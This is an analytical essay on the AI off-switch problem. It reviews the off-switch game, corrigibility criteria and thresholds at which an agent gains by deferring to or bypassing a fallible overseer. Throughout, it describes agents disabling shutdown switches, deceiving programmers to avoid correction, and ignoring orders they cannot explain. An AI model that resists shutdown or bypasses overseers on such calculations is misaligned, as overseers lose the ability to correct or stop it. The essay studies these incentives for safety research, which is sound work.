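# The off-switch problem when the overseer can only partly predict the agent

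## The off-switch problem and its basic model

The off-switch problem, also called the shutdown problem, is the problem of building an artificial agent that leaves people able to switch it off. An agent is an AI system that picks its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal, and its overseer is the person or body with the power to stop it. Ordinary machines such as lamps do not raise the problem, because they cannot interfere with their own switches. A system that plans ahead and can act on the equipment and people around it may be able to, and it will often have a reason to. The problem is part of the study of corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating those who give it.

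### The reason to keep running

An agent can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing, with no value placed on its own survival, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, which causes a delay that lowers its score by 0.02, its expected score is 0.98. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch. The same reasoning applies to most tasks that take time. Stephen Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal.

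*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent clever enough to see that its goal was a mistake would still not welcome correction. Suppose the programmers meant to give the agent one goal but accidentally gave it another. The agent may well work this out, but it rates every outcome by the goal it has, and by that standard a future in which it pursues the intended goal is a poor one. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, perhaps by letting the programmers believe that they made no mistake.

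Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the step from "staying on would help" to "the agent will resist". The paper points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer, and that staying on against people's wishes can set back some of these goals while serving others. Whether the agent resists then depends on what all its goals are and how much weight each has. This seems right, but it narrows the argument rather than refuting it. The coffee robot still resists, because its score leaves out everything its owner cares about except the coffee. The objection also suggests a remedy, which is to make the agent pursue the overseer's own interests.

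### What Soares and colleagues asked for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too.

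Leaving a button alone is thus only part of what they require. An agent would also fail the test if it talked its programmers out of pressing a working button, or if it obeyed its own button but handed its work to a copy without one.

They then reduced the problem to a single button so that they could analyse it. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They examined several goal functions, including utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down, but found none that met all these demands. They also rejected the idea of penalising deception and interference with the button, because an agent under such a penalty still gains from influencing its programmers and so has a reason to search for methods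 that the wording of the penalty fails to cover.

They were no more hopeful about making the agent uncertain of its goal. Their example is an agent instructed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers trust that they can voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent still has things to learn, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug works better, but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise, so pressing the switch gives it no information relevant to its goal.

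### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models uncertainty that a press of the off switch could resolve. The model has two players, an agent and an overseer, and one action that the agent might take. The action's value to the overseer is u, measured relative to shutdown, which has a value of 0. The action would therefore leave her better off than shutdown if u is positive and worse off if u is negative.

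The agent moves first. It can bypass the overseer by acting without leaving her a usable switch, defer to her by proposing the action and leaving her free to stop it, or switch itself off. She has a move only if the agent defers. That move, her verdict, is either to let the action go ahead or to switch the agent off.

| The agent's move | Result if she would stop it | Result if she would let it go ahead |
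|---|---|---|
| Bypass and act | u | u |
| Defer | 0 | u |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each verdict has one column of results, with no separate score for the agent, because the two players have a common payoff, meaning that every outcome is worth the same to both. The overseer knows u, but the agent has only a probability for each value that u might take. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that people cannot write down in full what they want, so even a well-instructed agent starts with some doubt about it.

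### The proof

Write E[...] for the agent's expected value, which is the average over all the values it thinks possible, each weighted by its probability, and max(x, y) for the larger of two numbers. Acting at once is worth E[u]. Switching off is worth 0. The best the agent can do without asking is therefore max(E[u], 0). If it defers, the overseer lets the action go ahead when u is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so the result is max(u, 0), and deferring is worth the average of that. The central result is

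E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

because max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, whatever u turns out to be, and so its average cannot be less than the average of u or less than 0. On the right-hand side the agent chooses between the action and shutdown before anyone has consulted the facts about u. On the left the overseer makes the same choice with those facts in hand.

The inequality is strict whenever the agent gives some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative. Deferring then beats acting by the expected loss that the overseer prevents, and it beats switching off by the expected gain that she allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the smaller of the two margins the agent's incentive to allow shutdown.

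A small example makes the quantities concrete. The agent gives probability 0.7 to u = +10 and probability 0.3 to u = -20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an overseer who is always right is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The agent gains 6 by deferring because it avoids a 0.3 chance of losing 20. It therefore has a reason to defer even though it thinks the action is more likely good than bad. If it were 99 per cent sure of the +10, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so the gain would shrink to 0.2. If it gave the +10 a probability of only 0.6, acting would be worth -2 and an agent left to itself would switch off, but deferring would be better still, at 6. The incentive to defer is greatest at a probability of two-thirds, where acting and switching off are worth the same.

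In Russell's example, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, calculates the expected value of booking outright and of asking her first. If Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between -40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is -10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, and the figures are 40 and 40.5. Half a unit is a small margin for a safety property to depend on, since any drawback to asking that outweighed it would make booking outright the better choice.

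This result depends on a link between the verdict and u. Suppose the overseer let the action go ahead with some fixed probability p, regardless of its value. Deferring would then be worth p × E[u], which cannot exceed max(E[u], 0), so the agent would have no positive reason to leave the switch usable. The result therefore requires an informative switch, meaning one whose use would change the agent's estimate of the action's value, given everything the agent already knows.

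Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who can learn a fact for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it. As Neth observes, the analogy is imperfect, because Good's theorem would apply to an agent that learns the overseer's opinion and then decides for itself, whereas a deferring agent lets her decide. The two agents make the same choice as long as her verdict is right. If it may be wrong, an agent could do better by hearing it and then ignoring it, and Good's theorem doesn't rule that out.

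Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds an agent for an unknown customer, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but past that point it also made the agent less useful, and usefulness fell faster when the agent had more actions to choose among.

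### What the result assumes

The proof is short because the model settles so much in advance. It needs at least these conditions:

1. The overseer knows u. For any action the agent might propose, she can tell whether it would leave her better or worse off than shutdown. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe this as the assumption that she knows everything the agent does, and they regard it as a major limitation, since the agents that people most need to be able to stop may be the ones with the most information of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves left uncertainty about the agent's plans to later work.

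2. She does not err. She stops the action exactly when u is negative, with no slips, misunderstandings or bad days; otherwise the agent has to weigh her mistakes against its own.

3. The agent asks once, and asking is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the overseer responds to the first proposal by telling the agent to shut off. The agent learns that this action was bad, but 99 rounds remain in which some other action might prove good, so it does better to sit out the round and stay on. They found that a third reply, "wait", restores the result if she uses it properly. Cost is harder to remove. A household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug would be safe and close to useless, and an agent that shares its owner's interests will count her time as a loss and sometimes act without asking.

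4. The payoff really is common. An agent with a score of its own, such as sales closed or tasks completed, would learn from a rejection that the overseer disliked its plan, and would have no reason to care.

5. The agent models her correctly. Every number in the proof is the agent's estimate, so its incentive follows from what it believes about her and not from what she is like. An agent that wrongly thinks her infallible will defer, and will then draw false conclusions about what she wants when she approves something harmful by mistake. One that wrongly thinks her careless may bypass her although she is right. MIRI's *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects to resting so much on this. It is better, on Carey's view, for obedience to shutdown commands to depend on something like one small verified module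 than on a correct set of beliefs about everything the overseer might value.

The basic model has two further background conditions. First, the overseer's verdict must be the agent's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a condition on a par with the agent's uncertainty and the overseer's competence. Second, the agent must maximise expected value and be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts both parts of this condition, partly because exact revision is computationally intractable and partly because designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes prefer not to learn. He adds that nothing in the design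 of present AI systems obviously corresponds to decision rules of this kind. The game describes the reasons an agent would have, and experiments are needed to find out how far any actual system acts on them.

Real overseers satisfy the first condition only in part. They may foresee only some of an agent's moves, or foresee the moves but not their results, or the results but not what those are worth. In the example, an overseer who could not tell the +10 from the -20, and who gave them the same odds as the agent does, would approve every time, since the action is worth 1 on average. Deferring to her would then be worth 1, the same as acting without her, so the agent would have no reason to ask. Deferring to an overseer who can partly predict the agent is worth somewhere between 1 and 7, the value of deferring to one whose verdict is perfect. Which of the conditions fail when her foresight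 is only partial, and does the agent still have a reason to defer when they do?

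## Working out what the overseer cannot predict

An overseer may fail to predict four different things about an agent:

1. Its moves: what it will do next.
2. The results: what those moves will bring about.
3. The value of the results: whether they will leave her better or worse off than shutdown would.
4. Resistance: whether the agent would let her stop it, which depends partly on what it expects her to do.

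The overseer's verdict in the off-switch game depends on u, the value of what the agent's moves lead to. She can estimate u by predicting the moves, working out their results and deciding what the results are worth. If she can't predict the moves, she can often still foresee the result and judge it. Even when she knows every move, she may be unable to tell whether the outcome will be good.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

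IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose the overseer is an amateur player who can stop the program. She cannot reliably predict its next move, because if she could, she would play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states the general rule, which is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The rule does not apply to noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no program can surpass them.

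Reading the program's code would not help the overseer much. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) describes a box containing an elaborate machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. The overseer could in principle calculate Deep Blue's moves on paper, but the game would be over long before she finished.

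She can still predict that Deep Blue will beat her friends. Nobody could have been certain that it would beat Kasparov, since *Chess and Informatics* records a score of only 3.5 to 2.5, but a win against amateurs is almost certain. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a name to this state of being able to predict an agent's success without predicting its moves. As an agent becomes more capable in some domain, an observer becomes less confident of its exact actions and more confident that it will achieve its goal.

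A thought experiment on the same page shows why the overseer can be confident that Deep Blue will win. She assigns a probability to each move it might make. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Her forecast of the result must therefore rest on her knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves for their chance of winning, rather than on her forecast of the moves.

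The overseer should also draw opposite conclusions when the two programs surprise her. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and its opponent should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. If she stopped Deep Blue whenever a move looked wrong to her, she would therefore stop some of its best moves, even though she could judge well whether to enter it in a tournament.

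*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. She can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To do so, she has to believe that the friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. A reader commenting on the essay at the forum LessWrong objected that this is unremarkable. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

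The objection is fair, and it helps to show what the overseer needs. To be confident in the result, she needs only a system that keeps correcting its course towards a target she knows, not a superior intelligence. A thermostat shows its target on the dial, and the visitor has good reason to trust her friend's intentions, but an overseer is often unsure what an AI agent's target is.

### Knowing the moves but not their value

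Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. He could learn the position of every pipe, and perhaps even follow instructions for building the machine, without realising that it would cool a room, because he doesn't know the physics that connects the parts to their effect. Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. The agent's solution relies on rules its observers don't know, so they might not recognise it as a solution even if they saw it in advance. An overseer in this position would have a complete list of the agent's moves and might still reject a useful plan or approve a dangerous one.

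Explaining the results to the overseer would not always be enough either. A patient may know exactly what an operation will do to her body but not whether she would prefer the life that follows. She knows the action and its results, and is uncertain only about how much she would value them.

### Approving an agent without knowing what it will do

Vingean reflection means judging an agent by how it chooses when its exact choices cannot be known in advance. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, had to decide whether to run it without knowing what moves it would play. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how the program searched through possible continuations and concluded that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

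Soares and Fallenstein made the subject part of MIRI's research agenda, but they were concerned with a slightly different case, in which an AI system builds a more intelligent successor or rewrites itself into one. The builder cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because a builder that could would already be as clever as the successor. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that a drone's program obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running an entire war has far more freedom and will think of strategies that nobody listed beforehand. Anyone who approves the general has to rely on more abstract reasons.

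It is hard to make such reasons precise. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the constraint. The report introduces a longer paper by the same two researchers, which reviews work on agents that rely on formal proofs instead. Ideally, such an agent could reason that its successor uses sound logic much like its own, so whatever the successor proves is true. To do that, the agent must be able to prove, for any statement P, that if P is provable in its own logic, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about P can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including the false ones.

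Researchers have found partial ways round this "Löbian obstacle" in simplified models, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed Vingean reflection as an open problem, alongside corrigibility. The obstacle may not apply to a human overseer, because she does not reason by formal proof, and MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But she still has to approve an agent on abstract grounds, and she is usually worse placed to do so than Deep Blue's programmers, who wrote the search themselves and knew what it was searching for. Developers train most current AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so much of the evidence about a system's goals has to come from watching what it does.

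### What past behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out mathematically how far a record of an agent's behaviour can be used to predict what it will do when conditions change, for agents that act on a model of the world.

A structural causal model represents the world as a set of variables, in which a fixed rule computes each variable from some of the others and from hidden chance factors. To represent an intervention, such as a drug that holds blood pressure at a certain level, one replaces the rule for the affected variable with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. The agent has its own causal model, called its world model, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the situations, the decisions, their outcomes and the agent's scores, but not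 the rules of either model. She has enough data to know the effects of every available decision in the original environment.

Her inferences need some link between what she sees and what the agent believes. Bellot and colleagues supply one by assuming that the agent is grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the original environment are correct. Training might make this a reasonable assumption. They then define two degrees of predictability in a changed environment:

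- An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because the decision is not the best one under any world model that fits the record.
- An agent is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision but one, so that she knows what it will do.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The record shows how 100 typical patients fare on each. Forty of them have blood pressure at a particular level.

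| Patients in the record | Number | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at that level | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Other blood pressure | 60 | 20 | 20 |

B looks better overall. But suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The record shows what happens to the 40 who would have been at that level anyway, but not how the other 60 would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. The agent could therefore hold different beliefs about those 60 that all fit the record. Bellot and colleagues construct two such world models. In one, B works for 80 per cent of patients taking the second drug and A for 20 per cent. In the other, B works for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent. An agent with the first model prescribes B and one with the second prescribes A, although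 nobody could have distinguished the two agents by their earlier behaviour.

The observer can calculate how bad B might look to the agent. Among the 40 patients she has information about, B leads A by 20. In the worst case for B, the other 60 would all do well on A and badly on B, which turns the lead of 20 into a deficit of 40. This is -0.4 as a fraction of all patients, the lower bound in the paper. The same calculation for A gives -0.8. Since either treatment might look worse than the other to the agent, she cannot rule out either one, and the agent is not even weakly predictable.

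The observer could predict more if 90 of the 100 patients in her record had already been at the relevant blood pressure, and 80 of these had done well on B and 30 on A. B would then lead by 50, and only 10 patients' responses would be unknown. Even if all 10 favoured A, B would still be ahead by 40, so no agent that fits this record would choose A. In a case like this, with two options and one fixed variable, the observer can rule out an option when its rival's lead in the record is larger than the share of cases she has never seen under the new condition. Here, ruling out A also makes the agent strongly predictable, because only B is left.

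Several things make prediction easier or harder:

- Watching a grounded agent in more than one environment narrows the possibilities.
- If the agent learns that the rule for some variable has changed but the nature of the change is unspecified, the observer can rule out nothing, however long the record.
- Partial information about the new environment can help, but it may not be enough. When the system moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have the relevant blood pressure, the lower bounds are -0.55 for B and -1 for A, and -1 is no better than having no record at all.
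- Small errors in the agent's beliefs widen the range. In one calculation they lowered the two original bounds from -0.4 and -0.8 to -0.55 and -0.88.

An agent may pursue something other than the score its observer measures, and this is the most important complication for the off-switch problem. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that outcome is good. The bounds then fall to -0.64 and -0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the measured one, both bounds fall to -1 and the record is useless for predicting the AI's choices.

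An observer cannot work out some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when nothing changes. By one common test, a decision is unfair if the person would have fared differently had they belonged to another group. The observer can never establish from behaviour alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are even close to fair. She can do somewhat better with harm, because she can use the record of the agent's behaviour to set limits on how much worse off the agent thinks its decision leaves people than some default would have.

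All these limits apply to an observer who can see only the agent's behaviour. Someone who could inspect the agent's world model might learn more. But few real overseers have seen every option tried often enough to know its effects, so most will know less than the theorems allow.

### When an unpredicted move matters

Unlike this observer, an overseer with a switch does not have to forecast the treatment, because an agent that defers will propose one. Suppose it proposes B for the patients on the second drug, and that stopping it would mean giving them A. She now knows the move, but she still cannot tell whether B is better, because she does not know what the results would be. The real world could be any of the models that fit the record, so the value of B relative to A could be anywhere between -0.4 and 0.8.

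In the off-switch game, the overseer's verdict has to track value. This suggests that failing to predict the agent's moves matters only to the extent that it makes that verdict less accurate. The amateur who oversees Deep Blue can judge whether to let it play without foreseeing any of its moves. Knowing every move is not enough either, since the reader of the blueprint has that knowledge and still cannot judge the machine. The harm from wrong verdicts depends on how often the overseer errs and in which direction.

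In a harder case, the harm lies in the moves themselves. Suppose a self-driving car offers to get the overseer to the airport by six, taking a short cut past a school at speed. The car shares her interests but is unsure how she feels about such driving. The odds and values are the same as in the earlier example, with +10 if she would be glad of the short cut and -20 if she would think it reckless. If the car mentions only the destination and the time, she has nothing to object to and will approve the trip either way, so deferring to her is worth only 1. If it also shows her the route and the speed, she will stop it whenever she objects, and deferring is worth the full 7.

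The rule handles this case correctly, because her ignorance of the moves is what makes her verdict unreliable. But shortening the rule to "moves do not matter if she can foresee the result" would be a mistake, because the result people foresee is usually the one they asked for, and the drive can also result in a frightened or injured child. This problem is easy to miss in chess, where the only result that counts is who wins.

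An overseer approving a self-driving car's trip does not need to know every turn, and the car could hardly tell her in advance because it has to respond to traffic. It is enough for her to rule out the turns she would object to. Weak predictability lets her do this if the decisions she can exclude are the harmful ones. If she knows that the car never speeds near schools, she can approve the trip without seeing a map. But if she has inferred this from its past driving, she should check whether it was ever short of time, because a car that drives carefully with time to spare may still speed when it is late.

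## Calculating whether a fallible overseer is worth asking

An overseer who can only partly predict an agent will sometimes stop a good action or approve a bad one. An agent that shares her interests may still do best to defer to her, because its own guesses can be wrong too. Whether it should defer depends on how often each of them errs and how serious those errors are.

### How accurate she has to be

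Take again the action that has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth -20. Let g be the expected gain from the good case, 0.7 × 10 = 7, and let l be the expected loss from the bad one, 0.3 × 20 = 6. Acting at once is worth g - l, or 1, and switching off is worth 0. Now suppose the overseer's verdict is right with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. If the agent defers, it collects the gain when she rightly approves and suffers the loss when she wrongly approves, so deferring is worth

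gq - l(1 - q).

This is at least as good as acting when q is at least g/(g + l), and at least as good as switching off when q is at least l/(g + l). The agent therefore has no better option than deferring when

q ≥ max(g, l)/(g + l).

In the example, the threshold is 7/13, or about 0.54. Deferring is worth 1.8 if the overseer is right 60 per cent of the time, and 4.4 if right 80 per cent of the time. These hypothetical figures illustrate the method.

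The threshold is lowest, at one-half, when the agent's expected gain from acting equals its expected loss. It rises as the agent becomes surer of the action. If the agent gave the +10 outcome a probability of 0.99, the overseer would have to be right 98 per cent of the time. The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. In the hotel example, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the room, but the worst hotel would be worth −10 to her and the best 90. Her answer would have to be right almost 99 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

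Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The car is almost certain of what it should do, so the threshold is close to 1, and the toddler's judgment is little better than random. This conclusion seems right for toddlers, but the same calculation would lead an overconfident agent to bypass a competent adult.

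An agent that is certain the action is good has an l of 0 and a threshold of 1, so any chance of a mistaken veto gives it a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tested this on agents that learn a person's tastes from examples. In each of 1,000 simulations, the agent saw 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to defer about a new option. Agents that kept track of their uncertainty about the person's tastes sometimes deferred, but an agent that kept only its best estimate never did.

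### When she errs more in one direction

An overseer who cannot follow a proposal will usually lean towards approving it or towards stopping it, so she needs two accuracy figures. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that her verdict is right in each case. In the notation used here, if she approves a fraction a of good actions and a fraction d of bad ones, deferring is worth ga - ld. (The paper's theorem as printed multiplies the loss by her accuracy on bad actions instead of her error rate, but the last line of the proof has it right.)

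Their derivation treats a fallible overseer as a perfectly rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli and colleagues call this assumption counterintuitive, and it is, as a description of how people think. But it doesn't affect the calculation, because she can give only two verdicts, so every mistake means giving the wrong one.

The table applies the formula to several overseers. Some understand only a fraction of the agent's proposals, judge those correctly, and treat all the others alike.

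| Overseer | Good actions approved | Bad actions stopped | Verdicts that are right | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Follows half, approves the rest | 100% | 50% | 85% | 4 |
| Follows half, vetoes the rest | 50% | 100% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 70% | 1 |
| Follows one in ten, vetoes the rest | 10% | 100% | 37% | 0.7 |
| Vetoes everything | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 |

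An overseer who approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of the actions are good. That is well above 0.54, but deferring to her is worth the same as acting without her. An overseer who vetoes half the proposals can be right less often and still be far more useful. A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead unless the overseer is about equally reliable on good and bad actions.

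If an overseer vetoes every action she doesn't understand, and approves fewer than one in seven good actions as a result, the agent does better by acting without asking her. This is awkward for designers of oversight, because her cautious policy gives the agent a reason to bypass her. An overseer who approves what she doesn't understand never gives this agent such a reason, as long as asking does not itself lower the agent's payoff, but she also lets through every bad action she doesn't understand.

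Both results follow from what the agent would believe after hearing her verdict. Deferring beats acting only if a veto would make the agent expect the action to do harm, and it beats switching off only if an approval would make the agent expect the action to do good. When she understands one proposal in ten and vetoes the rest, her veto lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value from 1 to about 0.3. The veto is informative, but the estimate is still positive, so the agent would rather go ahead. An overseer who approves everything, or vetoes everything, gives the agent no information.

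### A threshold for normal beliefs

Most actions can turn out in more than two ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed an agent whose belief about an action's value is normal, meaning a bell curve, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. Their overseer makes mistakes according to a softmax rule: she approves an action of value u with probability

1/(1 + e^(-u/b)).

The parameter b measures how noisy her judgement is, in the same units as value. When b is 1, she approves an action worth +2 about 88 per cent of the time and one worth +0.1 about 52 per cent of the time. Her error rate approaches zero as b approaches 0, and her verdict approaches a coin toss as b grows large.

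Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that deferring to this overseer is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|m| ≤ s²/(2b),

where |m| is the size of m, ignoring its sign. Their proof works by shifting the bell curve sideways. The accuracy threshold gives the same answer more quickly. Suppose m is positive, so that the agent would act if it could not ask, and consider only the possibilities that the action is worth +x or -x, for some amount x.

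1. On a bell curve, the odds that the value is +x and not -x are e^(2mx/s²) to 1.
2. Under the softmax rule, the odds that the overseer judges the action correctly are e^(x/b) to 1.
3. The agent stands to gain or lose the same amount, so deferring is worthwhile if she is at least as likely to be right as the agent is when it guesses that the action is good. This requires x/b to be at least 2mx/s².
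4. The x cancels, which leaves m ≤ s²/(2b). The overseer is therefore accurate enough at every size of x or at none.

If m is negative, the same steps apply with switching off in place of acting.

With s = 2 and b = 1, the limit on |m| is 4/2 = 2.0. An agent with a mean of 2 thinks the action is 84 per cent likely to be good, so it will defer until it is surer than that. If the overseer is twice as noisy, with b = 2, the limit falls to 1.0, and the agent starts to bypass her once it is more than 69 per cent sure. Doubling the agent's spread makes the limit four times as high.

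### Do softmax errors fit an overseer who cannot follow?

A softmax overseer makes most of her mistakes about actions that hardly matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the rule to represent someone who occasionally goes wrong in "unimportant" situations. She is therefore more useful than an overseer who makes as many mistakes but makes them equally often whatever is at stake. At the limit just calculated, with m = 2, s = 2 and b = 1, the softmax overseer is right about 84 per cent of the time, which is just enough to make her worth asking. The other overseer would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time.

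The rule suits an overseer who can see roughly what an action is worth and is a little careless. It does not suit one who approves a car journey knowing only the destination and the arrival time, because she is no less likely to approve when the driving she hasn't been told about is more dangerous. Mistakes may even become more common as the stakes rise. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that people judge long, complicated plans much less reliably than single steps, and an agent is likely to need such plans for its larger tasks.

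Benavoli and colleagues consider a different kind of error, in which the overseer always chooses correctly between two options if their values differ by more than a fixed amount, and cannot choose if they are closer. Their main conclusion, that an agent will defer to a fallible overseer only if it is uncertain what she wants, still holds. But this model also confines her mistakes to near ties. In their running example, a person comparing risottos made with different amounts of butter may be unable to tell two similar ones apart. She can taste both, whereas an overseer who cannot follow the agent must choose between options she has not experienced.

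Wängberg and colleagues avoid the softmax rule. Their five numbers are sufficient only if the overseer's errors are unrelated to the size of the gain or loss, although the paper presents them as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of errors. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the overseer approves only those worth 19. She approves half of the good actions but secures 95 per cent of their value, whereas the formula would give 50 per cent. Weighting each verdict by the amount at stake makes the formula exact. Anyone estimating a real overseer's accuracy should do the same, since many correct verdicts on small matters are weak evidence of how she would judge a rare proposal with much at stake.

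### When the agent misjudges her

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when an agent has the wrong model of its overseer. In the paper's setup, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot tries to infer her preferences from them before deciding whether to obey. A robot that always obeys can do no better than her own decisions. The best possible robot with a correct model of her does at least as well on average, and it obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational.

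The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the overseer cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed too much, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards including too many considerations.

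The worst case is an order that the robot's model of human preferences cannot explain. A robot of this kind carries out an order only if it would be best under some preferences the robot considers possible. Suppose a car's model assumes that its owner cares only about the speed and cost of a journey. If she orders it to take a slower, more expensive road around a school, no weighting of speed and cost explains the order, so the car will treat it as a mistake and ignore it. Her order contains the information missing from the car's model, but the car counts it as evidence that she is unreliable.

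Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards:

- The robot can estimate her preferences by choosing those that make her past orders most likely. It then makes the same choices whatever level of noise it assumes in her judgement, so misjudging that level does no harm. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection.
- The robot can obey a fixed number of orders at the start, ten in their simulations, and check how often it would have followed each one had it been the first it ever received. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always do so. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying.

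In the simulations, the second safeguard improved results when the model had gaps and did not worsen the final results when it had none. Both safeguards were developed for noisy but broadly rational people, so they may help less with an overseer who errs because she cannot understand the robot. The paper advises eventually aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and meanwhile ensuring they err on the side of obedience.

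### When asking has a cost

If each question costs an amount c, deferring is worth that much less, and the threshold becomes

q ≥ (max(g, l) + c)/(g + l).

In the base example, a cost of 1 raises the threshold from 0.54 to 0.62. At a cost of 6, only a perfect overseer is worth asking, and above 6 no overseer is. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any cost, an agent with no uncertainty will never defer, even to an overseer who is always right. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not attach a penalty to the messages she sends the agent. This is sensible advice about scoring, but answering the agent still takes her time.

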